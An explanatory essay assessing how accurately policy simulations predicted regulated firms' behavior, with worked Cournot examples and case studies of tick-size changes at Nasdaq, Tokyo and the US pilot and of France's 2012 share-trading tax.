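# How well simulation models have predicted regulated firms' behavior before policies took effect

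## What policy simulations are and how their predictions can be scored

A policy simulation is a model, usually run on a computer, that predicts how firms will respond to a rule before it takes effect. Stock exchanges, regulators and academic economists have all used them. In the late 1990s, a company called BiosGroup simulated dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange before it switched to prices in cents. Alexander Outkin, who helped build the model, describes the work in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*. Other researchers simulated the electricity trading rules that England and Wales adopted in 2001.

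Policy simulations are attractive because nobody can run a real market twice, once with a rule and once without, and a bad rule can cost a great deal before anyone repeals it. But firms are hard to simulate because they have money at stake, watch each other, and look for ways to comply that regulators did not anticipate. Once a rule has been in force for a few years, there is evidence to test whether simulations can account for this behavior.

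### A game with two firms

In a game-theoretic model, each firm chooses its best move given the moves of the others. To build one, the modeler names the players, lists the moves each may make (the action set) and writes down each player's payoff, usually its profit, for every combination of moves. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no firm would gain by changing only its own. The modeler represents a proposed rule by changing the players, action sets or payoffs. A tax or compliance cost changes payoffs, and a ban removes moves from the action set. The predicted response is the difference between the equilibrium with the rule and the equilibrium without it.

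In the Cournot model, an old and simple example, firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. For electricity, economists often prefer a supply function model, in which each firm offers a schedule of quantities at different prices, as generators do. To see how the Cournot model works, suppose two firms sell the same good. If they sell Q units between them, the price is 40 − Q, and each unit costs 4 to make. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns a profit of q × (40 − q − r − 4), which is highest when q = 18 − r/2. The same formula applies to the rival, so each firm is making its best choice given the other's only when both make 12 units. Total output is then 24, the price is 16, and each firm earns 144.

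Now a rule adds 6 to the cost of every unit. Each firm's best quantity becomes 15 − r/2, so each makes 10. The price rises to 20 and each firm's profit falls to 100. The model therefore predicts that output will fall by a sixth and that customers will pay 4 of the extra 6, while the firms absorb the other 2.

That split depends on how the firms treat each other. The same rule in the same market gives different numbers when the firms collude and act as one seller than when they ignore their own influence on the price and compete until it equals cost.

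| How the two firms behave | Total output, before and after | Price, before and after | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They collude | 18, then 15 | 22, then 25 | 3 |
| Cournot equilibrium | 24, then 20 | 16, then 20 | 4 |
| They take the price as given | 36, then 30 | 4, then 10 | 6 |

All three assumptions send the price up. They disagree by a factor of two about how far.

### Agents that learn

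An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers follow or learn rules of behavior, and their interaction produces the market outcome. Outkin regards such models as an extension of game theory because they also have agents and strategies, though the modeler does not solve for an equilibrium. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe the usual procedure. The modeler writes a population of software agents, each with its own data (such as a firm's costs) and its own rules. A rule can be as broad as "seek greater utility" or as narrow as cutting prices by 5 percent when inventory exceeds a target. The program then has the agents interact over repeated rounds and records the resulting prices and quantities. Most of these models include chance, so the modeler repeats the run many times with different random numbers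 to get a range of results. Axtell and Farmer liken each run to a small theorem showing where the agents end up if they start in certain states and behave in a certain way. A run does not show whether real firms start in those states or behave that way.

Suppose the two firms above don't calculate the equilibrium, and each instead produces whatever would have earned it the most against its rival's last quantity. Both start at 12. When the rule takes effect, both cut to 9, which is below the new equilibrium of 10. In the following rounds each produces 10.5, then 9.75, then 10.125, getting closer to 10. The simulation reaches the same answer as the equilibrium calculation, but it also predicts the path the firms take to get there, including the initial overshoot.

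Simpler learning agents do not always reach the equilibrium. *Modelling Cournot Games as Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (2022) uses the same market before the rule, with a cost of 4 and two to six firms. Its simplest agents mostly repeat the quantity that has earned the most so far and occasionally try another at random. Their joint output matched the equilibrium with two firms, but with more firms it was mostly between the equilibrium and the price-taking outcome. Two modified versions of the learning rule led the firms to hold output below the equilibrium, toward the collusive level.

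The agents' memory also affects which strategies they can learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a similar pair of firms whose agents remember nothing of past rounds. Such agents cannot represent trigger strategies, in which a firm restrains itself as long as its rival does and punishes any breach. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a result by Possnig that algorithms learning in a repeated Cournot game settle on collusion with positive probability when they can condition on more than the last period's price.

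A modeler's choice of learning rule could therefore move the predicted price rise from 4 toward 3 or toward 6 without any change in the policy under study. Economists have long complained about this. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) states the objection that the researcher is "both judge and jury", programming the agents and then seeing what they do.

### Firms that only minimize cost

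A cost-minimizing model assumes that firms find the cheapest way to comply and do not act strategically. The modeler lists each plant's technical options and their costs, adds the rule as a constraint (total emissions below some limit, for example), and has the computer find the combination that meets the constraint at the lowest total cost. Each firm takes prices as given, so in the two-firm market the whole 6 goes to customers.

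Because a model of this kind doesn't have to work out firms' strategies, it can include a lot of engineering detail, which suits environmental policy. But its predictions can be wrong if its list of options is incomplete. If firms can meet the rule with an unlisted process that adds only 4 to the cost of each unit, the model overstates the price rise by 2, even if the firms are as unstrategic as it assumes.

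### Fitting the past and the Lucas critique

All three kinds of model have some parameters whose values can't be looked up. Modelers calibrate these parameters, which means setting them so that the model reproduces data already observed. According to Axtell and Farmer, the most common approach is to try many parameter values and keep those whose output is closest to the data.

A model can match past data closely and still predict wrongly. In a market where the price has been 16 and total output 24 for years, a Cournot model with two firms and a cost of 4 reproduces both numbers exactly, and so does a cost-minimizing model with a cost of 16. If the cost rises by 6, the price goes to 20 in the Cournot model and to 22 in the cost-minimizing one. Past prices and quantities fit both models equally well, so choosing between them requires finding out what the good costs to make. In *Agent-based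 models* (2016), an introduction written for the Bank of England, Arthur Turrell points out that a model with many options in its construction can match real data spuriously, which is called overfitting. This is a problem for every sort of model, but Turrell thinks calibration is even harder for agent-based ones, because they typically reproduce broad patterns rather than exact figures and there are several ways to judge whether a pattern matches.

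A more basic reason to distrust a good fit comes from *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in which the economist Robert Lucas criticized the large statistical models that economists then used to compare government policies. These models consist of the decision rules of people and firms. Lucas argued that those rules are the best responses to the circumstances people and firms expect, so a new policy changes the rules by changing the circumstances. A simulation that keeps the old rules therefore cannot validly compare the policies.

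In the two-firm example, an analyst who watches the firms for years will find that each makes 18 units less half of its rival's output. This relation is exact, and it forecasts well as long as nothing changes. But the 18 depends partly on the old regulations, and the new rule lowers it to 15. A simulation that keeps the 18 will show the rule having no effect. Lucas's examples come from the wider economy. People who plan their spending around long-run income will hardly cut it for a tax surcharge they know is temporary. The share of disposable income they spend therefore jumps as soon as the tax takes effect, and a model fitted to earlier years gets the effect wrong. Lucas granted that the models of the day forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence they could evaluate a policy.

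Lucas allowed that an outsider has some hope of predicting how people will respond to a policy change if the government makes the change openly and people understand it, since the outsider and the people affected then have the same facts. A regulation with a published text and a start date comes closer to meeting these conditions than most economic policy does.

Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) concede in *ADAGE* that the critique applies to agent-based models whose agents follow fixed rules. Their agents instead learn behavior that depends on what they observe, including the policy, so they respond to a new tax rate without anyone rewriting their rules. In one test, a simulated government taxes income and assets while simulated households decide how much to work and save. The households do adjust, but the test compares them with a simulated economy without taxes, so it doesn't show whether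 people would adapt in the same way.

*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) goes further by using real data. Its adaptive agents, driven by a language model, forecast infections and unemployment during the COVID-19 pandemic with lower errors than the alternatives. This result is encouraging for the reply to Lucas's critique, though households in a pandemic are quite different from regulated companies. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* also holds that such agents are less open to the critique, because they can reason about circumstances that nobody programmed. Turrell is more cautious, arguing that it is hard to build an understandable model with agents that always find their best course, and that the most interesting behaviors tend to be the hardest to protect against the critique.

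Agents can also learn only the actions that the model lets them take. If real firms respond to the extra cost by moving production to a place where the rule does not apply, agents that can only choose quantities will never learn to do the same.

### Forecasting, or comparing designs

Some modelers say that forecasting is not the purpose of their simulations. Mizuta (2019), in *An agent-based model for designing a financial market that works well*, defends simulation as a way to find out which mechanisms could make one market design work better than another. For that purpose, Mizuta prefers a simple model that people can understand to a faithful copy of a real exchange. Mizuta treats the outputs as only "possible" results and leaves the question of whether they will occur to other methods, such as the study of real trading data. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen reasons to build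 a model other than prediction, including setting plausible bounds on outcomes and exposing trade-offs. Epstein observes that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will occur. Turrell takes a similar view of most economic uses of simulation, but notes some successful forecasts of electricity demand and mortgage repayments.

Simulations can also be used to search for weaknesses in a policy. Outkin's team let some of their simulated dealers learn, partly to find strategies that real dealers had not yet discovered. Finding a workable loophole this way is useful to a regulator even if no firm ever uses it.

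Axtell and Farmer are more ambitious. They think it reasonable for policymakers to test regulations in advance with agent-based models, and they see "huge potential" for prediction in models calibrated to data on individual firms and people. They also acknowledge an unsolved problem, which is that a forecast has to start from the present state of every agent, and the data for that rarely exist. If the modeler fills in plausible states that are not fully consistent with each other, the simulated economy fluctuates erratically at the start and the forecast is less accurate.

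The distinction between forecasting and exploring is fair, and a modeler who said beforehand that a simulation was exploratory should not be faulted for an inaccurate prediction. But the distinction becomes an excuse when a result was presented in a regulatory debate as an estimate of what a rule would do and was called exploratory only after the estimate proved wrong.

### Scoring a prediction

Asking four questions about a prediction is more useful than judging it right or wrong overall, which leaves out most of what one would want to know.

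The easiest test is whether the outcome moved in the predicted direction, but it is often a weak one. In the two-firm market, the predicted price rose under every assumption about behavior, so a modeler would deserve little credit for predicting the increase. Getting the direction right counts for more when informed people had expected the opposite.

Was the size about right? Here the rival models part company, with a price rise of 3, 4 or 6.

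A prediction can be scored on whether the effect occurred when and where the model predicted. Output may fall two years later than predicted, or it may fall at small firms when the model predicted a drop at large ones.

A prediction can also be scored on whether firms responded in the ways the model assumed. Suppose the price rises by 4, as predicted, but because one firm closed a factory, a response the model did not include. The prediction is right by luck, and the model will be a poor guide to the next rule.

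These questions are all hard to answer, because other things change while a rule takes effect. Suppose that a recession cuts demand in the month when the extra cost of 6 arrives, so that the price is now 28 less total output. Each firm makes 6 units and the price is 28 − 12, or 16. Without the rule, each firm would have made 8 units and the price would have fallen to 12. That 12 is the counterfactual, what would have happened without the policy. Measured against it, the rule raised the price by 4, exactly as the Cournot model predicted. Comparing prices before and after the rule would miss this effect, because the price was also 16 before. A modeler who had forecast a price of 20 would have predicted the rule's effect correctly, even though the forecast was 4 too high.

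Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it, most often from similar firms that the rule does not cover. These estimates can be wrong because customers may move to the exempt firms, which changes those firms too. Covered firms may also start to adjust as soon as the government announces the rule, so data from before it takes effect may already reflect its influence. Behavior can also shift for reasons unrelated to the policy. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) mentions financial crises and technological breakthroughs as examples.

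The strength of the evidence also depends on when the modeler made the prediction. The best evidence is a prior prediction, one published before the policy took effect, because the modeler could not have known the outcome. A backtest is computed after the event using only data that existed before it. It can be nearly as informative, but the modeler knows the outcome and may, without any dishonesty, have tried several versions and kept the one that worked. The weakest evidence is a fit made afterwards, in which the modeler adjusts the model until it reproduces what the firms did. Such a fit can show that an explanation is possible, but not that anyone would have predicted the result. Each claim in a study has to be graded separately, because a modeler may publish the direction of a change in advance but work out its size only once the data are in.

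## Price steps on stock exchanges: Nasdaq, Tokyo and the US pilot

Every stock exchange has a tick size, the smallest step by which a share price may change. The tick size helps determine what investors pay to trade. Dealers known as market makers quote a bid, the price at which they will buy a share, and a slightly higher offer, the price at which they will sell it. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, called the spread, is income for market makers and a cost for investors. It normally can't be smaller than one tick.

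A large tick can therefore keep trading expensive, while a very small one reduces the market's depth, the number of shares available at the best prices. A trader can jump ahead of a waiting order by improving on its price by a single tick, and when that costs almost nothing, people post smaller orders.

### Six predictions for Nasdaq

Starting on 12 March 2001, Nasdaq cut its tick from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. BiosGroup had been simulating the change since about 1998. In the model Outkin describes, agents trade a single stock whose true value drifts at random. Investors see only a noisy version of that value. Some buy when the price looks low relative to that noisy value, and others follow the recent price trend. Market makers know more than investors because they see the flow of orders, and they have to find quotes that earn a profit.

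Some agents follow fixed strategies written by the modelers, while others learn through neural networks or by trial and error. When an agent goes bankrupt, an evolutionary procedure chooses its replacement's strategy. Outkin (2019) reports in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* that a dealer that learned what spread to quote was the most profitable in many conditions, but not in very volatile markets or in markets with tough "parasites", traders who undercut the best quote by one tick while supplying little depth.

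A smaller tick makes it cheaper for parasitic traders to get ahead of other traders' orders. Getting ahead of an order for 1,000 shares costs $62.50 when the tick is a sixteenth of a dollar and $10 when it is a cent. When the simulation included many parasitic traders, cutting the tick left the price further from the stock's true value.

The team calibrated the model on Nasdaq's audit trail, which identifies the market maker behind each trade and is available to few researchers. They first matched the overall distributions of prices, volumes and trade sizes, and then reproduced the behavior of individual market makers. Outkin puts the precision of the simulated strategies at up to 60 or 70%. The audit trail was valuable because ordinary market data may not be enough to determine a model's parameters. Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, found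 that when simulations of intraday trading are used naively, many of their parameters are not robustly tied to data.

Six main predictions came out of the project.

| Prediction | Support that the modelers later cited |
|---|---|
| Prices will reflect the stock's true value less well (worse price discovery) | Strong but indirect evidence |
| Trading volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600% | None |
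| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Signs that some types of investor did not benefit |
| Market makers' strategies will shift abruptly (a "phase transition") | "Unambiguous support" |
| Spreads may cluster at certain values more often | Clustering of quotes, in a Nasdaq study |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | More stepping ahead of customers' orders, in the same study, and the later growth of high-frequency trading |

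The team presented a paper on the simulation in March 2000, a year before the switch, so these can reasonably count as prior predictions. But the list of six comes from accounts written afterwards.

Darley and Outkin (2007) also assessed their own predictions one by one in *Validation*, a chapter of their book about the project. In his 2019 slides, Outkin concluded that "5 of the 6 likely outcomes actually occurred". He didn't identify the outcome that didn't occur, but it was probably the one for volume, the only prediction for which his written account offers no support. Much of the evidence came from economists at Nasdaq, which had also supplied the data for the model.

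The volume prediction was too wide to be of much use. For a stock trading a million shares a day, the model allowed for anything between 1.15 million and 7 million. A rise of less than 15% would still have contradicted it, but testing it means separating the effect of the tick from that of the collapse in technology shares in 2001. Evidence from other tick cuts is mixed. *A Tale of Two Consequences* (2016) reports that researchers who studied a 1998 tick cut in Tokyo found narrower spreads but no definite increase in volume. In *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, Rindi and Werner (2017) describe a much more precise forecast by the economist Lawrence Harris, who predicted in 1994 that a cut from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth would reduce spreads by 38% and raise volume by 34%. They judge that later studies largely confirmed this.

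The wealth prediction could hardly fail, because almost any mixture of winners and losers would count as "ambiguous". In the simulation, investors became slightly poorer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The prediction of an abrupt shift in strategies had a firmer basis, because the team had already seen such a shift in trading records from 1997, when Nasdaq cut its tick from an eighth to a sixteenth. But it doesn't specify how large a shift would count. The clustering prediction has a direction, but it is worded with "may", so the opposite result wouldn't strictly contradict it. The simulated spreads clustered even though none of the agents colluded, whereas economists and regulators in the 1990s had treated clustered spreads on Nasdaq as a sign of collusion among dealers.

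The prediction about parasites has the strongest support. *Sub Penny and Queue Jumping* reviews independent studies of US stocks after the switch to cents, and reports that depth at the best prices fell while market makers took part in more trades. This suggests that undercutting, the mechanism the simulation had pointed to, had increased. The growth of high-frequency trading is weaker support, since faster computers would probably have encouraged it at any tick size. The modelers describe their evidence on price discovery as indirect.

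The switch was meant to narrow spreads, and the same review reports that they did fall afterward. BiosGroup's six predictions did not include a fall in the average spread or an estimate of its size. Mizuta similarly complains that the model had too many parameters and concentrated on which investors earned more, so it couldn't be used to discuss what a good tick size would be.

### A number for the fall in spreads

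*Tick size and spreads* (Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka, 2004) used a simulation called KapSyn to estimate how much spreads would change if the tick fell from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent. In KapSyn, traders are more likely to take an action the more they stand to gain from it. Market makers who attract too few orders narrow their spreads, and those who earn less than the average widen them. Forty simulated traders, each with a billion dollars, dealt in four Nasdaq stocks in rising, volatile and falling markets. The researchers ran the simulation 15 times for each of seven tick sizes between 50 cents and one cent, then fitted a straight line to the results for each stock and type of market. Based on these lines, the estimated change in the spread ranged from a rise of 2.82% to a fall of 15.51%.

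These figures are at best a backtest, though the abstract calls them "a reliable forecast of the real effects". The article mentions that Nasdaq had completed its switch on 9 April 2001, and the simulated stocks start at roughly their prices from the beginning of that month.

To support the forecast, Loistl and colleagues apply the same method to the 1997 tick cut. For stocks above $10, they simulate a fall of 13.67%, and two studies of real trading had found falls of 10.94% and 14.72%. A third study had found a fall of 18.67%, against 14.93% for the comparable simulated stock. These results are closer to the measured falls than Harris's 38%, which is twice the largest of them, but the match depends on using the rising market. For the same three stocks, the average simulated fall is about 7.6% in the falling market and 6.6% in the volatile one.

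The straight lines are a bigger problem because they make it hard to see what happened in the simulation. The table shows the falling market, the closest of the three to conditions in early 2001.

| Stock and starting price | Simulated spread with a tick of 6.25 cents | Simulated spread with a tick of 1 cent | Change in the simulation | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm, $7 | 9.2 cents | 4.4 cents | −52% | −6.3% |
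| Cisco, $18 | 11.2 cents | 13.7 cents | +22% | +0.4% |
| Juniper, $44 | 32.6 cents | 3.0 cents | −91% | −7.2% |
| Genzyme, $96 | 73.0 cents | 5.9 cents | −92% | −15.2% |

The simulated spreads of the two expensive stocks almost vanished, while Cisco's grew. The fitted lines turn these erratic results into modest changes, largely because they also have to fit ticks as large as 50 cents. In seven of the twelve cases, the slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero. KapSyn got the direction right, since ten of the twelve published figures are falls and real spreads did fall. The size of the forecast depends more on the lines than on the simulated traders. Loistl and colleagues compare only their 1997 figures with real trading.

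### Tokyo's trial of smaller ticks

In 2013, before the Tokyo Stock Exchange began its trial, Mizuta and three colleagues published a simulation of how tick size affects competition between exchanges, in a working paper series of the exchange's parent company. A thousand agents take turns ordering one share of a stock. Each predicts the price from a fixed fundamental value, the recent trend and random noise, weighted differently for each agent. The stock trades on two exchanges, A and B, which are identical except that A starts with 90% of the trading and has a different tick size. An agent whose order can be filled immediately sends it to the exchange with the better price. If the prices are the same, or the order has to wait, the agent picks an exchange at random, with probability proportional to each exchange's share of recent trading.

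With a tick of 0.1% of the share price on A and 0.01% on B, exchange A lost all its trading within 500 simulated days. When both ticks were ten times smaller, A kept 77%, although its tick was still ten times as large as B's. A's losses depended on whether its tick was larger than the typical short-term price movement, about 0.05%. When it was, a lot of trading took place on B at prices that A did not allow. Traders had little reason to leave when A's tick was smaller than that, because prices moved freely across its ticks.

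This result is more useful than "volume will rise" because it gives a threshold that an exchange can compare with its own data. Mizuta's team made that comparison for 439 Japanese stocks in 2012. Rival trading venues had larger shares of the market in stocks whose ticks were large relative to their prices, as the simulation implied. But the data predate the working paper, so the agreement supports the mechanism but is not a successful forecast. Mizuta's later account does not follow the market shares through the 2014 trial, which would have been a better test of the simulation's predictions.

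The trial covered stocks in the TOPIX 100, an index of large Japanese companies. On 14 January 2014 the exchange cut ticks by 50% to 90% for stocks priced above ¥3,000, and on 22 July it introduced ticks of ¥0.5 or ¥0.1 for cheaper ones. Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum (2015) tested a formula against both changes in *How to predict the consequences of a tick value change?*

The formula applies to "large-tick" stocks, whose spread is almost always one tick. It depends on a number called η (eta), calculated from a list of trades. Each time the trading price moves by a tick, it either continues in the direction of its last move or reverses. η is the number of continuations divided by twice the number of reversals. When the tick is much too large, the price bounces between the bid and the offer, so most moves are reversals and η is close to zero. When η is close to 0.5, the tick is about right.

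The number also gives the cost of trading. In the underlying model, an investor who buys or sells immediately pays, on average, (0.5 − η) × the tick, compared with what the share is really worth at that moment. Market makers collect this amount. If η would exceed 0.5 they would lose money by quoting a spread of one tick, so they widen it, and the stock stops being a large-tick stock. For a change from an old tick to a new one, the formula is:

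new η = (old η + 0.1) × √(old tick ÷ new tick) − 0.1

The formula relies on earlier data showing that, for large-tick stocks, η multiplied by the tick is proportional to how much the price varies per trade. To predict how this variation will change with the tick, the formula also needs an assumption about how quickly the number of waiting orders grows with distance from the current price.

Canon's η, for example, was 0.06 before the trial, and its tick went from ¥5 to ¥1. The formula predicted a new η of 0.16 × √5 − 0.1, or 0.26, and the measured value was 0.23. The cost of immediately trading a share fell from about ¥2.20 to ¥0.27, and the formula predicted ¥0.24.

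Huang and colleagues had 18 months of data on 55 stocks. After they dropped stocks that were not large-tick or had too few usable days, 12 remained for the January change and 48 for the July one. The average error in η was just under 18% in January and just under 17% in July. Assuming that η would not change in January would have given an average error of 73%. Using the actual average outcome as the guess for every stock, which would have required knowing it in advance, would have given an error of about 26%. The formula therefore captured some of the differences between stocks, though its advantage was smaller than the comparison with 73% suggests. Some individual errors were large. For the drug company Astellas, the formula gave 0.66 and the outcome was 0.43.

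The formula also predicts which stocks will stop being large-tick. Across the two changes, it predicted this for 18 stocks and was correct for all of them. It predicted that 37 would stay large-tick and was correct for 30, if borderline outcomes count as correct. In all seven misses, the spread widened to more than about one and a half ticks. The formula therefore slightly overestimated how far the tick could be cut before a stock stopped being large-tick.

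The Tokyo exchange learned from the trial itself that some ticks were too fine. Atsushi Saito, then chief executive of the exchange's parent company, wrote to the US market regulator that spreads had narrowed most in the stocks with the greatest depth, and that depth had fallen as spreads narrowed. The exchange estimated that the trial saved investors ¥99.2 billion a year in spread costs. But only a few stocks priced between ¥3,000 and ¥5,000 had spreads below one yen. The new half-yen tick for that price range had therefore achieved little, and the exchange decided to return it to one yen.

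Huang and colleagues call their results "very accurate", and they are good for a backtest. The formula uses only data from before each change, and the article lists every stock, so readers can redo the arithmetic. But the article is dated July 2015, after both changes, and Rosenbaum had helped to devise the formula. Huang and colleagues could also already see the outcomes when they set the cut-offs that define a large-tick stock or a correct prediction.

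### The US pilot of a larger tick

The United States then tried the opposite change. In 2012 Congress, worried that few small companies were going public, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, to study the effects of the one-cent tick. Some legislators believed it left market makers too little profit to support small stocks. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015), its staff had advised against proceeding with a rule to increase ticks. The commission approved a two-year pilot instead. From October 2016, about 1,200 smaller stocks had a five-cent tick, while a control group with a similar number of stocks kept the one-cent tick.

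At the SEC, Charles Collver built an agent-based model of the pilot to study how the larger tick would affect market makers' profits. Collver's *A Zero-Intelligence Agent-Based Model of a Modern Limit Order Market* makes the code public. "Zero-intelligence" agents place orders at random within set limits. They help show how much of a result follows from the trading rules alone, but by design they can't switch to a stock because it has become more profitable. The first version of the study dates from July 2017, nine months into the pilot, so it was not a prediction made before the policy took effect.

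The outcome Collver modeled did move in the direction Congress wanted. According to *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks*, market makers' reported daily profits rose by about 40% in the stocks with the larger tick, a large increase but small relative to the fivefold increase in the tick. The reported data combine many stocks and firms, so they can't show which stocks became more profitable. In their main analysis, Rindi and Werner estimated potential profits for each stock and found that the gains came from stocks whose spreads had been narrow before the pilot.

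A better test of prediction comes from a game-theoretic model that Werner, Rindi and two colleagues circulated in 2015, before the pilot began. In the model, each arriving trader sees the waiting orders and chooses between trading immediately at the best available price and posting an order that may not be filled. The model predicts that when a narrow spread has to widen to five cents, a long queue of orders forms at the new price. When the spread is already wider than five cents, it predicts mainly that undercutting becomes more expensive, so traders are more willing to post orders and the spread may even shrink.

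| | Narrow spread: predicted | Narrow spread: measured | Wide spread: predicted | Wide spread: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Wider | Up 3.19 cents (112%) | Possibly narrower | Down 2.60 cents (12%) |
| Depth | More | Up 3,450 shares (326%) | More | Up 456 shares (82%) |
| Volume | More | No reliable change | Less | No reliable change |

Rindi and Werner made these measurements relative to the control group. Here, narrow spreads are those that were five cents or less before the pilot, and wide spreads are those that were ten cents or more.

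Predicting the wider spreads in the narrow group deserves little credit, because most of the widening was arithmetic. The percentages imply that these spreads started at an average of roughly 2.8 cents, so a five-cent tick forced them up by at least 2.2 cents, about two-thirds of the measured rise. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2018), a commentary by a large trading firm, calls this finding "self-evident". Predicting the narrower spreads in the other group is more impressive, since a larger tick could just as easily have widened those too. Markets Media's *Proposed Tick Size Pilot Draws Mixed Reaction* quotes an executive of the New York Stock Exchange's parent company who pointed out in 2013 that a larger tick need not mean a wider spread, and wondered what would happen to a stock with a seven-cent spread.

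The volume predictions failed. In their 2017 paper, Rindi and Werner wrote that the results confirmed the predictions "with the exception of volume". A later version of the same paper, Rindi and Werner (2019), used a revised theory that predicted a negligible effect on volume for stocks with narrow spreads and a small decline for the others, and they counted the absence of a significant change as a confirmation. The new prediction may well be the better one, but it was fitted after the results were known, and a reader who saw only the 2019 paper would give the theory credit for a success it didn't have.

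Even the measured effects of the pilot are somewhat uncertain. Spreads also widened in the control group, by 1.77 cents or 21%, although its tick had not changed. Rindi and Werner compared the control stocks with similar stocks outside the pilot and concluded that the pilot had caused most of this widening. Market makers may have shifted their attention to the test stocks, where profits were higher. If so, the control group does not show what would have happened without the pilot, and a five-cent tick for every small stock would have widened spreads by more than the comparison shows. Citadel Securities, however, reports that spreads in the control group rose by less than 1%. Its figure is relative to the share price, while Rindi and Werner's is in cents, but that difference hardly seems enough to explain the gap.

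### Why tick sizes were comparatively easy to predict

The Tokyo formula and the 2015 model both predicted spreads well, partly because exchanges are relatively easy to model. Van Oort, Ratliff-Crain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* that traders on an exchange have a limited set of actions and that markets produce a wealth of data for checking a model. A trader can buy, sell, post an order or cancel it. The exchange's computers reject any order at a forbidden price, so traders can't comply late, negotiate an exemption or argue about what the rule means. A model that includes these few actions therefore covers most of what firms can do in direct response to the rule.

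Researchers could also learn from repeated changes. Nasdaq cut its tick size in 1997 and again in 2001, and Tokyo's second step came six months after its first. Each change affected dozens or hundreds of stocks, and each stock was a separate test with thousands of trades. Most rules for firms, by contrast, are introduced once, affect a handful of companies, and take years to show results.

Predictions were less accurate where behavior depended on things outside the market for a single stock. Trading volume is one example, because investors choose both how much to trade and where. Rindi and Werner suggested in 2017 that orders had moved between public exchanges and private trading venues, which the 2015 model left out. Werner, Rindi and colleagues (2022) added a competing venue of this kind to a later version of that model, and the conclusions changed. A smaller tick now made market quality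 worse for all stocks, because orders moved between venues. Market makers may also have moved from control stocks to test stocks, which the model did not cover. Outkin's slides list other ways firms can make a prediction wrong, such as leaving the market, influencing the regulator or setting up their own trading venue.

The choice of what to predict also mattered. Spreads respond to a change in tick size within days and are easy to measure. Congress had asked about tick sizes because it wanted more companies to go public, but none of these models tried to predict whether more would.

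Although models have predicted spreads relatively well, the industry still asks for experiments. When the SEC adopted a rule for smaller ticks that would apply to thousands of stocks, Citadel Securities' *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) objected that the rule was based only on a stock's spread and ignored its depth. Citadel has a stake in the outcome because it earns money from spreads, but the objection fits what happened in Tokyo. The letter proposed a two-year pilot of 60 heavily traded stocks, randomly split into two groups.

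## France's 2012 tax on share trades

France introduced a tax on buying shares on 1 August 2012, after economists had spent about a decade simulating similar taxes. Such a tax leaves traders more choices than a new tick size, which they can do little about except trade at the prices it allows. They can buy before the tax starts, trade less, or find a contract that gives them the same profit without a taxable purchase.

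A tax on financial trades is often called a Tobin tax, after the economist James Tobin, who in 1978 proposed taxing currency trades. A tax of 0.2% costs little for an investor who buys a share and keeps it for years, but someone who reinvests the same money every week pays about 10% of it a year. Supporters expect the tax to drive out short-term speculators and so reduce volatility, the size of price swings. Opponents reply that other investors rely on speculators to trade with, so if speculators leave, the market becomes less liquid, meaning each order moves the price further, and volatility may rise.

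### What France taxed

France charged a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in companies headquartered in France and worth at least €1 billion, wherever in the world the trade took place. Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, counts 109 such companies.

*The Impact of Financial Transaction Taxes on Stock Markets* (Eichfelder, Noack and Noth, 2022) describes a long list of exemptions from the tax, many meant to protect liquidity. Market makers paid nothing on trades to serve clients. The tax covered only shares that the buyer still held at the end of the day, so day traders did not pay it. It also excluded nearly all derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a share.

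A separate tax of 0.01% was aimed at high-frequency traders, whose computers send large numbers of orders and cancel most of them.

### What the simulations predicted

Agent-based models published before August 2012 gave conflicting predictions of how a transaction tax would affect volatility. In a 2006 model by Westerhoff and Dieci, agents follow price trends, trade on the asset's fundamental value or stay out of the market, and more of them choose strategies that have done well. A low tax stabilized the market by driving out speculation. When only one of two markets had the tax, that market became less volatile and the other became more volatile.

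Mannaro, Marchesi and Setzu (2008), in *Using an artificial financial market for assessing the impact of Tobin-like transaction taxes*, found instead that a transaction tax raised volatility and reduced trading in their simulated market. Some of the agents trade at random, some on fundamental value, some with trends and some against them. All have limited money, and when there are two markets, they choose the one that looks more profitable.

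Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2009), in *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, tried to explain the disagreement by putting the same agents into two kinds of market. The agents forecast prices in much the same way as those in Mizuta's simulation of competing exchanges, and each may order one share a day. Each agent keeps a running average of its after-tax profits, and those with losses are less likely to trade. In the first market, orders wait in an order book until another agent accepts them. In the second, a dealer is always ready to buy or sell.

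The tax was unlikely to reduce volatility in the order-book market, because with fewer orders waiting, each trade moved the price further. In the dealer market, traders could always find someone to trade with, so the tax could reduce volatility by driving out speculative orders. Westerhoff and Dieci had assumed unlimited liquidity, which would explain their result in favor of the tax.

Paris had features of both simulated markets, so it was hard to say which version applied. The model's predictions for the two were opposite. French shares trade in an order book, but market makers place about 42% of the new orders that are not later cancelled. The law exempted market makers from the tax, just as the simulated dealer pays none.

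In *The Effects of a Financial Transaction Tax in an Artificial Financial Market*, published a year after the French tax began, Fricke and Lux (2013) simulated an order book with 500 agents, some of whom planned further ahead than others. As the tax increased from zero to 0.18%, volatility rose and then fell, spreads widened and trading declined. They stopped at 0.18% because the simulated order book was sometimes empty at higher rates. The French rate was slightly above 0.18%, yet trading in Paris continued much as before.

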